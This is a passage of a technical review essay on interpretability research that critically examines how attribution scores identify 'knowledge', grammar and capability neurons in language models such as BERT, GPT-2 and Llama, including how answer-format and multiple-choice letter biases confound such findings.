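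Zeroing the plural neuron made all the plural modifiers less likely and most of the singular ones more likely, with little effect on words that go with both singular and plural nouns. The effect extended to words that were not used in the search, such as "two", "several", "one" and "every". Zeroing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

The model's choices changed much less. BERT preferred the grammatical determiner in 100% of the pairs before the intervention and in 94.8% afterwards. In three variants of the task, with irregular nouns or an extra adjective, accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. A model that starts at 100% probably prefers the right determiner by a wide margin, so a neuron could matter a good deal without changing the choice. But if BERT kept the information only in these neurons, it should have had to guess without them.

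Niu and colleagues' main evidence that the neurons follow word statistics is the word "scattered". It usually comes before a plural noun, though no rule requires one, since English allows "scattered rioting". Zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" significantly less likely. Niu and colleagues also list "every" among the singular determiners to which the effect extended. Word statistics can explain both results, since "every" comes before singular nouns. The idea that the neuron represents several things seems to fit less well, because "every" implies several things just as "scattered" does, but two words are not much evidence.

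### One rule, different neurons

The neuron lists in the paper's appendix contain arguably stronger evidence. Niu and colleagues repeated the search on sentences where BERT had to fill in the noun or the verb. If neuron 1094 dealt with grammatical number in general, the search should also find it when BERT has to produce "horses" after "those", but it doesn't.

| Word to fill in (in bold) | What it must agree with | Neurons listed for the plural in BERT |
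|---|---|---|
| **those** horses | Noun | 1094 in layer 9 |
| those **horses** | Determiner | 1178 in layer 10, 2995 in layer 11 and about 20 others |
| the **dresses** crumple | Verb | 1178 in layer 10 and 2995 in layer 11 |
| the dresses **crumple** | Subject | 1073 and 1307 in layer 11 |

The neurons depend on what kind of word fills the blank. Neurons 1178 and 2995 are listed for plural nouns whether the noun agrees with a determiner or a verb, while the two halves of the determiner–noun rule have different neurons. The number neurons therefore fail the control in which the skill stays the same but the form of the answer changes. One would expect this if the neurons produce a plural form after other parts of the model have determined that a plural is needed. The lists include only neurons that passed the thresholds, so neuron 1094 could still have a smaller effect on nouns.

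### From grammar back to facts

Niu and colleagues infer that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" and that models may handle facts and grammar by the same mechanism. But finding grammar neurons with an attribution score shows only that the score is not specific to facts. Researchers can compute the score for any target, and they loosen or tighten the selection rule until a few neurons remain, so the search should return a few neurons for almost any predictable word. The neurons behind "Dublin" may be different from the grammar neurons, and they may carry knowledge.

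The paper argues that grammar is as localised as facts are. One of its measures is how similar the neurons' scores are from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. In BERT, the similarity was 0.55 to 0.67 for determiner–noun agreement, which is inside the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for the 34 factual relations, but that range is so wide that this is weak evidence. In GPT-2, the similarity was lower for grammar (0.15 to 0.24) than for facts (0.27 to 0.76), and the ranges do not overlap. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the grammar prompts were 1,000 unrelated sentences and the fact prompts were rewordings of one another.

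A more telling result is that some of the same neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 come up for both facts and grammar. Of the eight neurons that Balogh found recurring across unrelated facts, three (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910) are also on Niu and colleagues' list for masculine pronouns such as "himself", and a fourth, 2173, is on their list for singular verbs. Their grammar lists contain only about 20 neurons from that layer, so the expected overlap by chance is about 0.05 neurons. In Balogh's analysis, the first three push the model towards function words and the fourth suppresses wrong candidates.

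Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt into another's, for five pairs of countries, and this never made the model give the first country's capital. Five pairs is a small sample, though, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT are of the same kind as these. The neurons found for different relations in BERT barely overlap, which is a reason to think they aren't.

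### Editing facts

Niu and colleagues also tested whether edited facts behave like knowledge. After changing "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" to "Ottawa is the capital of Italy", they checked whether the model completed "The capital of Italy is" with Ottawa rather than Rome (symmetry). After changing a philosopher's field to linguistics, they checked whether the model called that person a linguist (synonymy). The edits themselves worked in 96% to 100% of cases. They passed the symmetry test in 24% to 25% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 33% to 34% in LLaMA-2 7B, and the synonymy test in 52% and 58%.

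These tests provide little evidence about attribution scores, because the edits did not use neurons selected by score. They used ROME, a 2022 method that rewrites the weights of a whole MLP layer. An edit also reveals little about where a model stores the original fact. Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the location that localisation methods identify. A failed symmetry test shows that the edit was narrow. The model may also store the two directions of a fact separately, which would still be knowledge, though of a limited kind.

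Niu and colleagues cite more relevant results from an earlier evaluation of edits to knowledge neurons themselves. These edits changed GPT-J's answer as intended in 11% of cases on one set of facts and 2% on another. For T5-XL, the figures were 23% and 48%.

### Replies and newer models

Researchers still use the method and its assumptions. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) assumes that knowledge neurons go beyond linguistic expression. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses Dai and colleagues' score to find neurons that represent knowledge about social bias.

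The weak effects of suppression may well be due to redundancy among neurons. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes "degenerate" knowledge neurons whose functions partly overlap, so that deleting one need not affect a given fact. But this redundancy makes the original claim harder to test, and the more neurons can stand in for one another, the less sense it makes to say that a fact is stored in a handful of them. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) found a larger effect with a different scoring method. Intervening on ten neurons lowered the average probability of the correct word from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B, though this effect was also measured on the task used to score the neurons.

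In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) accept part of the criticism and revise the thesis. For each fact, they calculated what share of the neurons found with any of its wordings were found with more than one. They classed facts as inconsistent if this share fell below a low cut-off. Under all three scoring methods they used, which were variants of integrated gradients, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. Even for the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, Dai and colleagues' method found only 16% of the neurons with more than one wording.

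They confirmed this by zeroing the weights of the selected neurons. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, using the neurons from one wording gave a success score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Using the neurons from all wordings raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons for such facts belong to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones the model uses.

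This is a serious problem for the original selection rule, which assumed that the neurons holding a fact would recur across wordings. It also counts against the view that the high-scoring neurons only promote the answer word, because the answer is the same in every wording and such neurons should recur too. Some high-scoring neurons may be sensitive to the phrasing of the question, which is a surface pattern in the input.

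The defenders' best evidence comes from testing facts in several languages. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, collected 7,849 facts in seven languages and combined each neuron's scores across wordings and languages. Suppressing or amplifying the neurons they selected affected the corresponding facts in various languages, and a single edit could change a fact in all of them. A neuron that promotes only the English word "Beijing" would not have these effects. But names are often spelled alike in related languages, and the researchers selected neurons that scored well across the same languages in which they measured the effects. A stricter test would select neurons in some languages and suppress them in others that use a different script.

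Another way to avoid the problem is to select neurons without using the answer. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to a name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They selected one neuron for each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities. Their results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

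Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X", set the model's internal state at that position to an average over entities, and switched on a single neuron for the named entity. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. The right answer reached the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. They chose the most effective strength for each entity, which raises the first figure, and the effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families. Still, switching on one neuron let the model recall facts about an entity that the prompt did not name, which is much more than promoting a particular answer.

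Nearly all these neurons (99%) are in the first six of the model's 28 layers, whereas Dai and colleagues found theirs near the top of BERT. They scored neurons only at the position of the blank, which biased their search towards neurons close to the output and meant it could not have found neurons that act where the name appears.

The entity neurons respond to more than spelling, since the neuron for Paris also came up for the city's name in other languages. But they don't always distinguish one entity from another. In Yona and colleagues' list, Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy.

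## Capability neurons for mathematics: agreement between samples and transfer between datasets

When the search for the neurons behind a single fact gives unstable results, researchers can instead look for neurons that matter across a whole dataset. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, programming and sentiment in *Capability Localization*, and concluded that a model's capabilities have their own neurons but its individual facts do not. Their mathematics neurons are very consistent from sample to sample. However, training such neurons on emotion labels raised a model's mathematics scores about as much as training them on mathematics did, so those scores probably depend a good deal on the form of the answers.

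### Knowledge neurons and random neurons

Huang and colleagues began with the claim that a handful of neurons hold each fact. They had GPT-4o reword 1,000 facts to give five wordings of each, then ran Dai and colleagues' neuron search on GPT-J. The search returned about 15 neurons per prompt, and the sets for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% on average. The overlap was 32.7% for ROME's method of locating facts, which picks out whole layers, and 7.2% for a method that picks out chains of connected components.

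These figures come from the body of the paper and match its summary table. The introduction instead gives 27.5% for knowledge neurons, 37.3% for ROME and 32.7% for the chains. The introduction is probably wrong, because Huang and colleagues also used the body's figures on their conference slides.

They consider a 37.3% overlap too low for neurons that are supposed to store a fact. It is still far above chance, because GPT-J has 458,752 MLP neurons and two random sets of 15 would share almost none. Some neurons clearly recur when the wording changes, although the answer also stays the same.

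Next, they repeated the original test of knowledge neurons on another set of factual questions. They doubled or zeroed the activations of the selected neurons, did the same to an equal number of random neurons, and counted how often the probability of the right answer moved in the expected direction.

| Intervention | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling raises the probability | 85.1% of samples | 72.3% |
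| Zeroing lowers the probability | 72.4% | 82.6% |

Zeroing random neurons did harm more often than zeroing the selected ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that this kind of test can't validate knowledge neurons. That is fair if the test counts only the direction of each change, because a fall from 40% to 39.9% then counts as much as a fall from 40% to 10%. Dai and colleagues measured the size of the change, which was far larger for their neurons than for their baseline.

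The results for random neurons are also strange. Fifteen neurons picked at random should be about as likely to hinder the right answer as to help it, so the figures should be near 50%. Perhaps Huang and colleagues used the same random neurons for every sample, in which case one neuron that slightly raises the probability of common answer words could skew all the counts. In a later table, they report an advantage of 11.4 points for knowledge neurons over the best of several random sets.

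### A score for a whole dataset

The capability score extends integrated gradients from one answer token to every answer token in a dataset $D$:

$$\text{Score} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\frac{1}{Y}\sum_{m=1}^{Y}\text{Attr}\big(y_m \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y_1,\dots,y_Y$ are the tokens of its correct answer, and Attr is the neuron's integrated-gradients score with $y_m$ as the target. The model's input for each target is the question and the answer tokens before $y_m$. A neuron's score is therefore roughly how much zeroing it would lower the probability of the next answer token, on average.

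Huang and colleagues select a neuron if its score differs from the mean by more than $\sigma$ times the spread of all the scores, usually with $\sigma = 6$. (Their formula uses the variance, but they presumably mean the standard deviation, because variance is not in the same units as the scores.) This selects between 0.08% and 0.28% of a model's neurons. For mathematics in Llama2-7B, it selects about 490. A selected neuron's score can be above or below the mean, so the set may include neurons that make correct answers less likely.

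The mathematics dataset is GSM8K, a collection of about 8,000 word problems for schoolchildren. *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of its worked solutions. The last step contains `<<48+24=72>>72`, and the final line is `#### 72`. The model only has to calculate 72 once and can copy it the other two times. The brackets and hash marks are part of the dataset's fixed layout.

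An average over all these tokens can easily favour neurons that handle layout. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens, of which 5 need calculation. A format neuron that adds 0.10 to the probability of each of the other 45 tokens scores $45 \times 0.10 / 50 = 0.09$. An arithmetic neuron that adds 0.40 to the probability of each of the 5 calculated tokens scores 0.04, although it has a much larger effect on the tokens that need calculation.

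Huang and colleagues write that their mathematics datasets also require some multiple-choice skill, so they may not have used the worked solutions. If the answers were option letters, they all had the same form, and the confound is at least as serious.

### Agreement between two halves

To test whether different samples yield the same neurons, Huang and colleagues split 1,600 GSM8K samples in half and selected neurons from each half. In Llama2-7B, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42%, with a Jaccard index of 0.93. Across three models and five datasets, the overlap ranged from 83.62% to 98.32%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons reflect something common to all the data in a dataset.

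That is true, but the common element could be anything that occurs in both halves. Both halves of GSM8K contain the same kind of problem with the same kind of answer, so the format neuron in the example above would outrank the arithmetic neuron in each.

Averaging over many samples also produces high agreement almost automatically. If the scores from two single problems have a correlation of $r$ across neurons, the average scores from two separate groups of $n$ problems have a correlation of

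$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

which is the Spearman–Brown formula from the theory of mental tests. With 800 problems in each half, a correlation of just 0.1 between single problems becomes 0.99 between the averages. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency in practice, since the overlap rose as they added samples and then levelled off. Agreement between halves shows that the average contains little noise, whatever it measures. Even a stable ranking can be wrong about which neurons have an effect, as happened with refusal neurons.

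This also undermines the contrast between capabilities and facts. The summary table reports 96.4% agreement for capability neurons and 37.3% for knowledge neurons, but the first figure comes from comparing averages over hundreds of prompts and the second from comparing single prompts. A fairer test would compare the neurons from two single GSM8K problems, or average the scores for one fact over hundreds of wordings.

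Shuffling the answers would be a better check than splitting the data. But if a researcher gave each question another question's worked solution, a model that had read `48+24=` could still calculate 72 without the right question. It would be better to replace the results inside the solutions with wrong numbers of the same length, and subtract the scores for the wrong numbers from the scores for the correct ones.

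### The same sum with two instructions

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues tried to separate the task from its content. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair were about the same calculation, such as "1+1=?", but one asked for the answer and the other for Python code. They report that the neurons for the two prompts in a pair overlapped by 15.6%, compared with 7.3% among all the prompts asking for an answer and 8.6% among all those asking for code.

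The formulas behind these figures differ. If $A_k$ is the set of neurons for the $k$-th calculation when the prompt asks for the answer, and $B_k$ the set when it asks for code, then

$$C_{\text{answer, code}} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|A_k\cap B_k|, \qquad C_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{N}\,|A_1\cap A_2\cap\dots\cap A_n|$$

where $N$ is the same in both. The 15.6% is an average over pairs, whereas a neuron counts towards the 7.3% only if it came up for all 1,000 prompts. That is a far harsher condition. If every neuron in a pool came up for each prompt with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, two prompts would share 95% of their neurons, but almost certainly no neuron would come up for all 1,000.

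Any two prompts share at least the neurons that all the prompts share, so the average overlap between "1+1=?" and "2*3=?", with the same instruction, must be at least 7.3% and could well be higher than 15.6%. Huang and colleagues don't report this overlap, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the instruction or the calculation matters more.

Switching from an answer to code changes both the skill and how the output looks, so the pairs would not isolate a skill in any case.

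### Training the selected neurons

For a more direct test of capability, Huang and colleagues trained the models further on a dataset while letting only some of the neurons change. They compared training the selected neurons with training equally many random ones. In a third version, they set the selected neurons to zero and trained all the others. Besides GSM8K, they used Emotion (texts labelled with emotions) and Code25K (code snippets). These are the accuracies after ten passes through the training data:

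| Model and threshold | Neurons trained | GSM8K | Emotion | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, σ = 6 | Selected | 25.75% | 44.93% | 55.68% |
| | Random | 5.25% | 14.99% | 53.05% |
| | All but selected | 25.06% | 49.99% | 46.48% |
| Llama2-7B, σ = 3 | Selected | 26.31% | 51.62% | 56.02% |
| | Random | 23.75% | 26.79% | 53.47% |
| | All but selected | 25.19% | 19.29% | 42.77% |
| GPT-J, σ = 3 | Selected | 27.38% | 48.58% | 52.53% |
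| | Random | 25.69% | 28.54% | 51.07% |
| | All but selected | 32.00% | 38.71% | 48.50% |

On Emotion, the selected neurons were much better than random ones in every case, though some advantage is expected. A high score means the answer's probability is sensitive to the neuron, so training that neuron can change the answers faster. This would be just as true of a neuron that only affects the choice of label.

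The GSM8K results look very different. Llama2-7B scored 0.00% before training, but *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists the same model at 14.6%. The model in Huang and colleagues' experiment was probably failing to answer in the required form. After training, whichever neurons changed, seven of the nine results are between 23% and 28%, close to the 25% a model would score by guessing among four options.

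Huang and colleagues do not state how many options each question had, so it is an inference that the models were guessing, but other evidence supports it. When Zhang and colleagues turned GSM8K into a test with four options, Llama-2-7B scored 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two other models of about the same size, BLOOM 7B and Pythia 6.9B, answered only B or C on 1,000 such questions. A model could therefore go from 0% to 25% by learning to produce an option letter, without improving at mathematics. In that case, the selected neurons would only be quicker to learn the form of the answer. If there were four options, the only GSM8K result clearly above guessing came from GPT-J after the selected neurons were removed.

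### Erasing the selected neurons

Zeroing the selected neurons without further training lowered accuracy considerably on two datasets. At the usual threshold, accuracy on Emotion fell from 17.63% to 3.38% in Llama2-7B and from 31.96% to 5.38% in Llama2-13B. On Code25K, it fell from 40.80% to 32.77% in the 7B model and from 45.95% to 18.06% in the 13B model. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

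The experiment has no meaningful result for mathematics because the two models started at 0.00% and 0.38% on GSM8K, so their scores had almost no room to fall. The paper's evidence that the mathematics neurons matter to performance therefore comes entirely from training.

With the looser threshold of 3, Llama2-7B got none of the answers on Emotion right. If it could no longer recognise emotions but still answered with one of the labels, it would have been right some of the time. The score of zero suggests that it had stopped giving valid answers.

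Huang and colleagues also zeroed the neurons selected on one dataset and tested the model on others, so their results can be used to calculate specificity gaps. In Llama2-7B, the score on Emotion fell 14 points when they zeroed its own neurons and 16 when they zeroed those for GSM8K or Code25K, a gap of about −2 points. The gap for Code25K was about 3 points. In Llama2-13B, the gaps were about 3 points for Emotion and 22 for Code25K.

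The last figure is the best evidence of specialised neurons in these experiments. But code also looks more different from the other answers than they do from one another, so neurons for writing code-like text would produce the same gap.

Zeroing the GSM8K neurons lowered accuracy on Imdb, a dataset of film reviews, by 37 points in Llama2-7B and raised it by 36 points in Llama2-13B. Both changes are hard to explain by the loss of mathematics neurons, but they could occur if zeroing changed the label that each model tends to give.

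### From GSM8K to other datasets

Training the GSM8K neurons on GSM8K also improved results on Meta_Math, another collection of mathematics problems. This is the main argument for a capability that extends beyond one dataset. The table gives the changes in accuracy for Llama2-7B, in percentage points, alongside those for the random-neuron control.

| Trained on | Neurons trained | GSM8K | Meta_Math | Emotion | Imdb | Code25K |
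|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Selected | +25 | +22 | −4.1 | +10 | +12 |
| | Random | +5.2 | +3.4 | −3.8 | +7.3 | +12 |
| | All but selected | +25 | +24 | −4.5 | −29 | +5.2 |
| Emotion | Selected | +24 | +25 | +26 | +35 | +12 |
| | Random | 0 | 0 | −2.6 | +9.1 | +12 |
| | All but selected | +1.4 | +0.4 | +32 | −26 | +4.5 |
| Code25K | Selected | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | −1.9 | +15 |
| | Random | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | +0.3 | +12 |
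| | All but selected | 0 | +0.3 | −13 | −3.5 | +5.7 |

Training the selected neurons on GSM8K raised the Meta_Math score by 22 points, compared with only 3.4 for random neurons. This gain is not clear evidence that a mathematical skill transferred, because training the Emotion neurons on emotion labels raised GSM8K by 24 points and Meta_Math by 25. Emotion labels can teach a model to choose an option or give a short answer in the expected form, but not to solve word problems.

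In GPT-J, training random neurons worked nearly as well as training the selected ones. Training on GSM8K raised the Meta_Math score by 26 points with the selected neurons, by 24 with random neurons and by 30 with all neurons except the selected ones. Training the Emotion neurons on the Emotion dataset raised the Meta_Math score by 25 points. The transfer therefore required neither the mathematics neurons nor mathematical training data, so it barely helps distinguish skill from shared format.

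Meta_Math is not an independent test of mathematics either, because 240,000 of its 395,000 items come from GSM8K. Yu and colleagues built it by rewording and reversing training questions from GSM8K and from a harder collection of competition problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the solutions, which mark the final answer with "The answer is:" instead of GSM8K's hash marks. If Huang and colleagues used these solutions, the transfer at least held across a change of layout. But both datasets would still have answers that work step by step towards a number, often about the same people and objects.

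Huang and colleagues write that training the GSM8K neurons had little effect outside mathematics, but the table shows gains of 10 points on Imdb and 12 on Code25K. Training random neurons on emotion labels produced the same gain on Code25K, so that gain probably means little. They also report that training the selected neurons in Llama2-7B raised accuracy on datasets not used in training by an average of 11.18 points, compared with 3.20 for random neurons. Nearly three quarters of the total gain comes from training on Emotion, and half of that share is the unexplained improvement in mathematics.

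The overlap between datasets also suggests that the method partly tracks surface pattern. The GSM8K neurons in Llama2-7B overlapped by 92% with those for Meta_Math and by 40% with those for Emotion. Huang and colleagues explain the 40% by abilities that both datasets require, including multiple choice and comprehension. If so, a fair number of the "capability neurons" for mathematics are neurons for answering multiple-choice questions. Emotion and Imdb both test whether a model can recognize sentiment, so if the method finds skills, their neurons should overlap much more than those for GSM8K and Emotion do, but the overlap was only 43%.

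## Multiple-choice answers and shortcuts: tests on reshuffled and unfamiliar questions

The Llama model that rose from 0% to about 25% on mathematics problems may only have learned to answer with an option letter. Multiple-choice questions are convenient for attribution because the whole answer is one token, but they give every skill the same few possible answers. Researchers have tried to correct for this by shuffling the options, comparing the right letter with the wrong ones, and discarding neurons that score highly on unrelated questions. These corrections remove many neurons that only produce letters, but some can remain after all three.

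### How a favourite letter or a lucky guess earns a score

Many models favour certain letters regardless of the options' content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) calls this selection bias. If the target is the probability of "B", a neuron that always makes "B" more likely scores highly whenever B is correct.

Researchers often score neurons only on questions that the model answers correctly, which can make the problem worse. Suppose a model can work out 40% of four-option questions and answers B to the rest. It gets 55% right, and 27% of its right answers are lucky guesses. Because every lucky guess is a B, B is the correct letter for 45% of the questions it answers correctly, compared with 25% of all the questions. Promoting "B" therefore helps more often on the questions used for scoring than on the full set.

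This may have happened in the search for truth neurons, which used only correctly answered questions with two options. One of the models that Li and colleagues studied, OLMo-2-7B, had an accuracy of 50.8%, which is about what guessing gives, yet it had 655 truth neurons, more than any other model. If a model always answered A, every question it got right would have A as the correct letter, and neurons that promote "A" would look like truth neurons. (A model could also score 50% by getting some questions right and falling for the misconception in the others.)

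Reordering the options shows how much a model's answers depend on the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put questions from 12 benchmarks to 41 models, once for each rotation of the options (ABCD, DABC and so on). A model that always picks the same option lands on each letter once, so only the questions on which its choice changes can make some letters more common than others. This gives an exact identity:

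$$\text{SD of the letters' shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among only those questions. More accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95), and flips were most common where the model's two leading options were close in probability. A letter preference therefore matters most on questions that are hard for the model.

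Ok and colleagues also combined the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse. This removed about a third of the flips, but partly because the model now consistently chose the same wrong option on some questions.

### Query-relevant neurons

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, wanted to score neurons on questions whose answers are longer than one token. They rewrote each question as multiple choice with four options, took the wrong options from other answers in the same field, and told the model to reply with only the letter. They used three prompt templates per question and shuffled the options.

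They then computed integrated gradients for the probability of the correct letter and summed them over the templates. To favour neurons that matter for only a few questions, they multiplied each neuron's score by

$$\log\frac{|C|}{n_i+1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n_i$ is the number on which neuron $i$ scores above a threshold. Search engines use a similar weight to play down words that occur in most documents. With 552 questions, a neuron that passes the threshold on just one gets a weight of 5.6, and a neuron that passes on all of them gets about zero. Finally, they took the top 20 neurons for each question and discarded any that passed the threshold on more than 30% of questions. This left about 13 to 15 neurons per question.

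Some of the discarded neurons clearly belong to the answer format. One promotes "B" and words that start with it, such as "Bill" and "Bureau", and another promotes "C". Others promote punctuation, months or common words such as "and". Most of them are in the top layer.

Chen and colleagues tested the neurons in Llama-2-7B by doubling their activations. The table gives the average change in the probability of the correct letter for the questions used to find the neurons and for random questions from other fields.

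| Neurons doubled | School subjects: own questions | School subjects: unrelated | Facts in six languages: own questions | Facts in six languages: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorers by the plain score | +932% | +922% | +1,081% | +162% |
| Weighted score, common neurons kept | +919% | +328% | +607% | +55% |
| Weighted score, common neurons removed | +77% | +18% | +249% | +7% |

In the school subjects, the plain score's top neurons made the correct letter about ten times as likely, whether or not the question was related. Yet doubling them changed whether the model's answer was right in only 1.4% of cases. These neurons may raise the probability of all four letters together, which would explain both results. The final set had a much smaller effect on probability but changed 12.6% of answers, so the corrections find neurons that help the model choose between options.

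According to the paper's appendix, however, some of the remaining neurons in the top layers still represent option letters. A neuron that promotes "B" only on certain questions could easily stay below the 30% limit.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted answers from a subject's neurons alone. They computed the gradient of each letter's probability with respect to the neurons and chose the letter with the highest total. On about 20 questions per subject, this was as accurate as the full model in biology (96%) and geography (89%) and nearly as accurate in chemistry (67% against 71%). But a letter's gradient is proportional to its probability, among other factors. If the neurons raised all letters equally, the highest gradient would belong to the letter the model already rated most probable. The wrong options in this test also came from other subjects, so recognising the topic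 could be enough to answer correctly.

### NeuronLLM: comparing the four options

NeuronLLM, a framework from January 2026, changes the target so that neurons which raise every letter no longer score highly. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* applies it to four tasks: naming the type of an entity (such as a person or a place), splitting a sentence into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. The search works as follows:

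1. Take five examples of a task and turn each into three "proxy questions" with the same four options in different orders. Each prompt also contains a role for the model, instructions and a worked example.
2. For each proxy question, compute integrated gradients for the probability of the correct letter among the four letters, ignoring all other tokens.
3. Add up each neuron's scores over the three proxy questions. The 5,000 highest-scoring neurons are "good" for that example and the 5,000 lowest-scoring are "bad".
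4. Discard neurons that are good for one example and bad for another.
5. Add up the remaining scores over the five examples and keep the 100 highest and 100 lowest neurons for the task.

The paper derives the target in step 2 from cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. If $P(k)$ is the probability of letter $k$ over the whole vocabulary and $y$ is the correct letter, the target is

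$$q_y = e^{-\text{CE}} = \frac{P(y)}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)}$$

With the logarithm of $q_y$ as the target, the activation-times-gradient formula from the "3+4=" example averages the neuron's effects on the logits, $w_k$, over the four letters alone:

$$s = a\Big(w_y - \sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}} q_k w_k\Big)$$

A neuron that adds the same amount to all four letters scores exactly zero, however much it raises the probability that the model answers with a letter. This rules out format neuron F from the earlier example without a shuffled target.

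The change makes a large difference. On 300 entity questions, boosting the neurons found with Chen and colleagues' target raised the probability of the correct letter by 139% and that of the wrong letters by 106%. Suppressing them lowered the probability of all four letters on 272 of the 300 questions. Boosting NeuronLLM's good neurons raised the probability of the correct letter by 155% and lowered that of the wrong letters by 23%.

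### Ablating the good neurons and exciting the bad ones

The researchers tested NeuronLLM on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Baichuan 2-7B, using 100 new examples per task with three orders each. To damage a task, they changed 100 neurons in total, zeroing good neurons and doubling the activations of bad ones. They tried different mixes of good and bad neurons and reported the most damaging, which favors NeuronLLM because the rival methods had no bad neurons to mix in. But zeroing the good neurons alone still did more damage than any rival method. It lowered accuracy by an average of 42% of its original value in Llama 2-7B (compared with 35% for the best rival), 46% in Baichuan 2-7B (compared with 24%) and 23% in Llama 2-13B (compared with 5%).

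The paper reports relative changes, which hide how close some of the models came to guessing. Converted back to accuracy and averaged over the four tasks, the results are:

| Model | Before | Task's own neurons changed | Neurons shared between tasks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 54% | 26% | 33% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 61% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 2-13B | 60% | 40% | 52% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. The paper also counts how often a model answers at least two of the three orders correctly. Guessing would do this on 16% of examples, and Llama 2-7B's rate fell from 50% to about 17%. A model would score this close to chance if it had lost the skills, but also if it could no longer match options to letters.

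The last column shows the damage from changing 100 neurons that the search found for more than one task. In Baichuan, changing these shared neurons did almost as much damage as changing each task's own set, and more on commonsense questions, which suggests that the second explanation accounts for a good part of the damage. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* attributes the shared neurons to abilities that all the tasks need. One such ability is following the prompt's instructions and replying with a letter, which is the most obvious thing the tasks have in common. Many of the shared neurons are in the later layers, where one would expect neurons that write out an answer, though general comprehension could contribute too.

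After the researchers removed the shared neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected the task they were selected for. In one test on Llama 2-7B, they selected enough neurons to raise accuracy on sentiment or commonsense questions by 10.7% of its original value. Boosting sentiment accuracy this way lowered commonsense accuracy by 11.8%, and boosting commonsense accuracy lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%. Neurons that only handle answer letters should help both tasks or harm both, so this is the paper's best evidence for task-specific neurons. However, the 10.7% gain took 500 neurons for commonsense and 1,200 for sentiment, far more than the 100 used in the main tests.

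A neuron can be specific to a task without being part of a general skill. The sentiment questions always offer "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "not sure", and "not sure" is never correct. A neuron that makes the model less likely to choose "not sure" would therefore count as good for sentiment.

### What shuffling removes and what it leaves

Shuffling moves an option's letter and its position together. It can therefore counter a preference for B and a preference for the second option, although it can't tell them apart. Consider a neuron that always adds 1 to the logit of "B", and suppose its activation is 1 on every question. Over a full set of four rotations, in which each letter is correct once, its scores add up to

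$$1 - \sum_{r=1}^{4} q_B^{(r)}$$

where $q_B^{(r)}$ is the probability of "B" in rotation $r$. The total is zero if the model gives "B" an average probability of 25%, and negative if the model already favours B.

Three shuffles of five examples balance the correct letters less evenly. If the orders are random, there is a 56% chance that at least one letter is correct in six or more of the 15 proxy questions. A neuron that promotes that letter could then gain an advantage. NeuronLLM's fourth step helps because such a neuron would probably be good for some examples and bad for others.

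A neuron that outputs "B" only after the model has chosen B is harder to filter out, as it was in the search for truth neurons. Its score drops only when the model wrongly chooses B, so in a model that is usually right, it would score well in every shuffle.

| What the neuron does | Comparing the four letters | Shuffling the options | Removing neurons shared between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all four letters | Removes it | No effect | Removes it |
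| Always favours "B" | No effect | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
| Writes out "B" once the model has chosen it | No effect | No effect | Probably removes it |
| Matches an option's text to its letter | No effect | No effect | Probably removes it |
| Discourages "not sure" | No effect | No effect | No effect |

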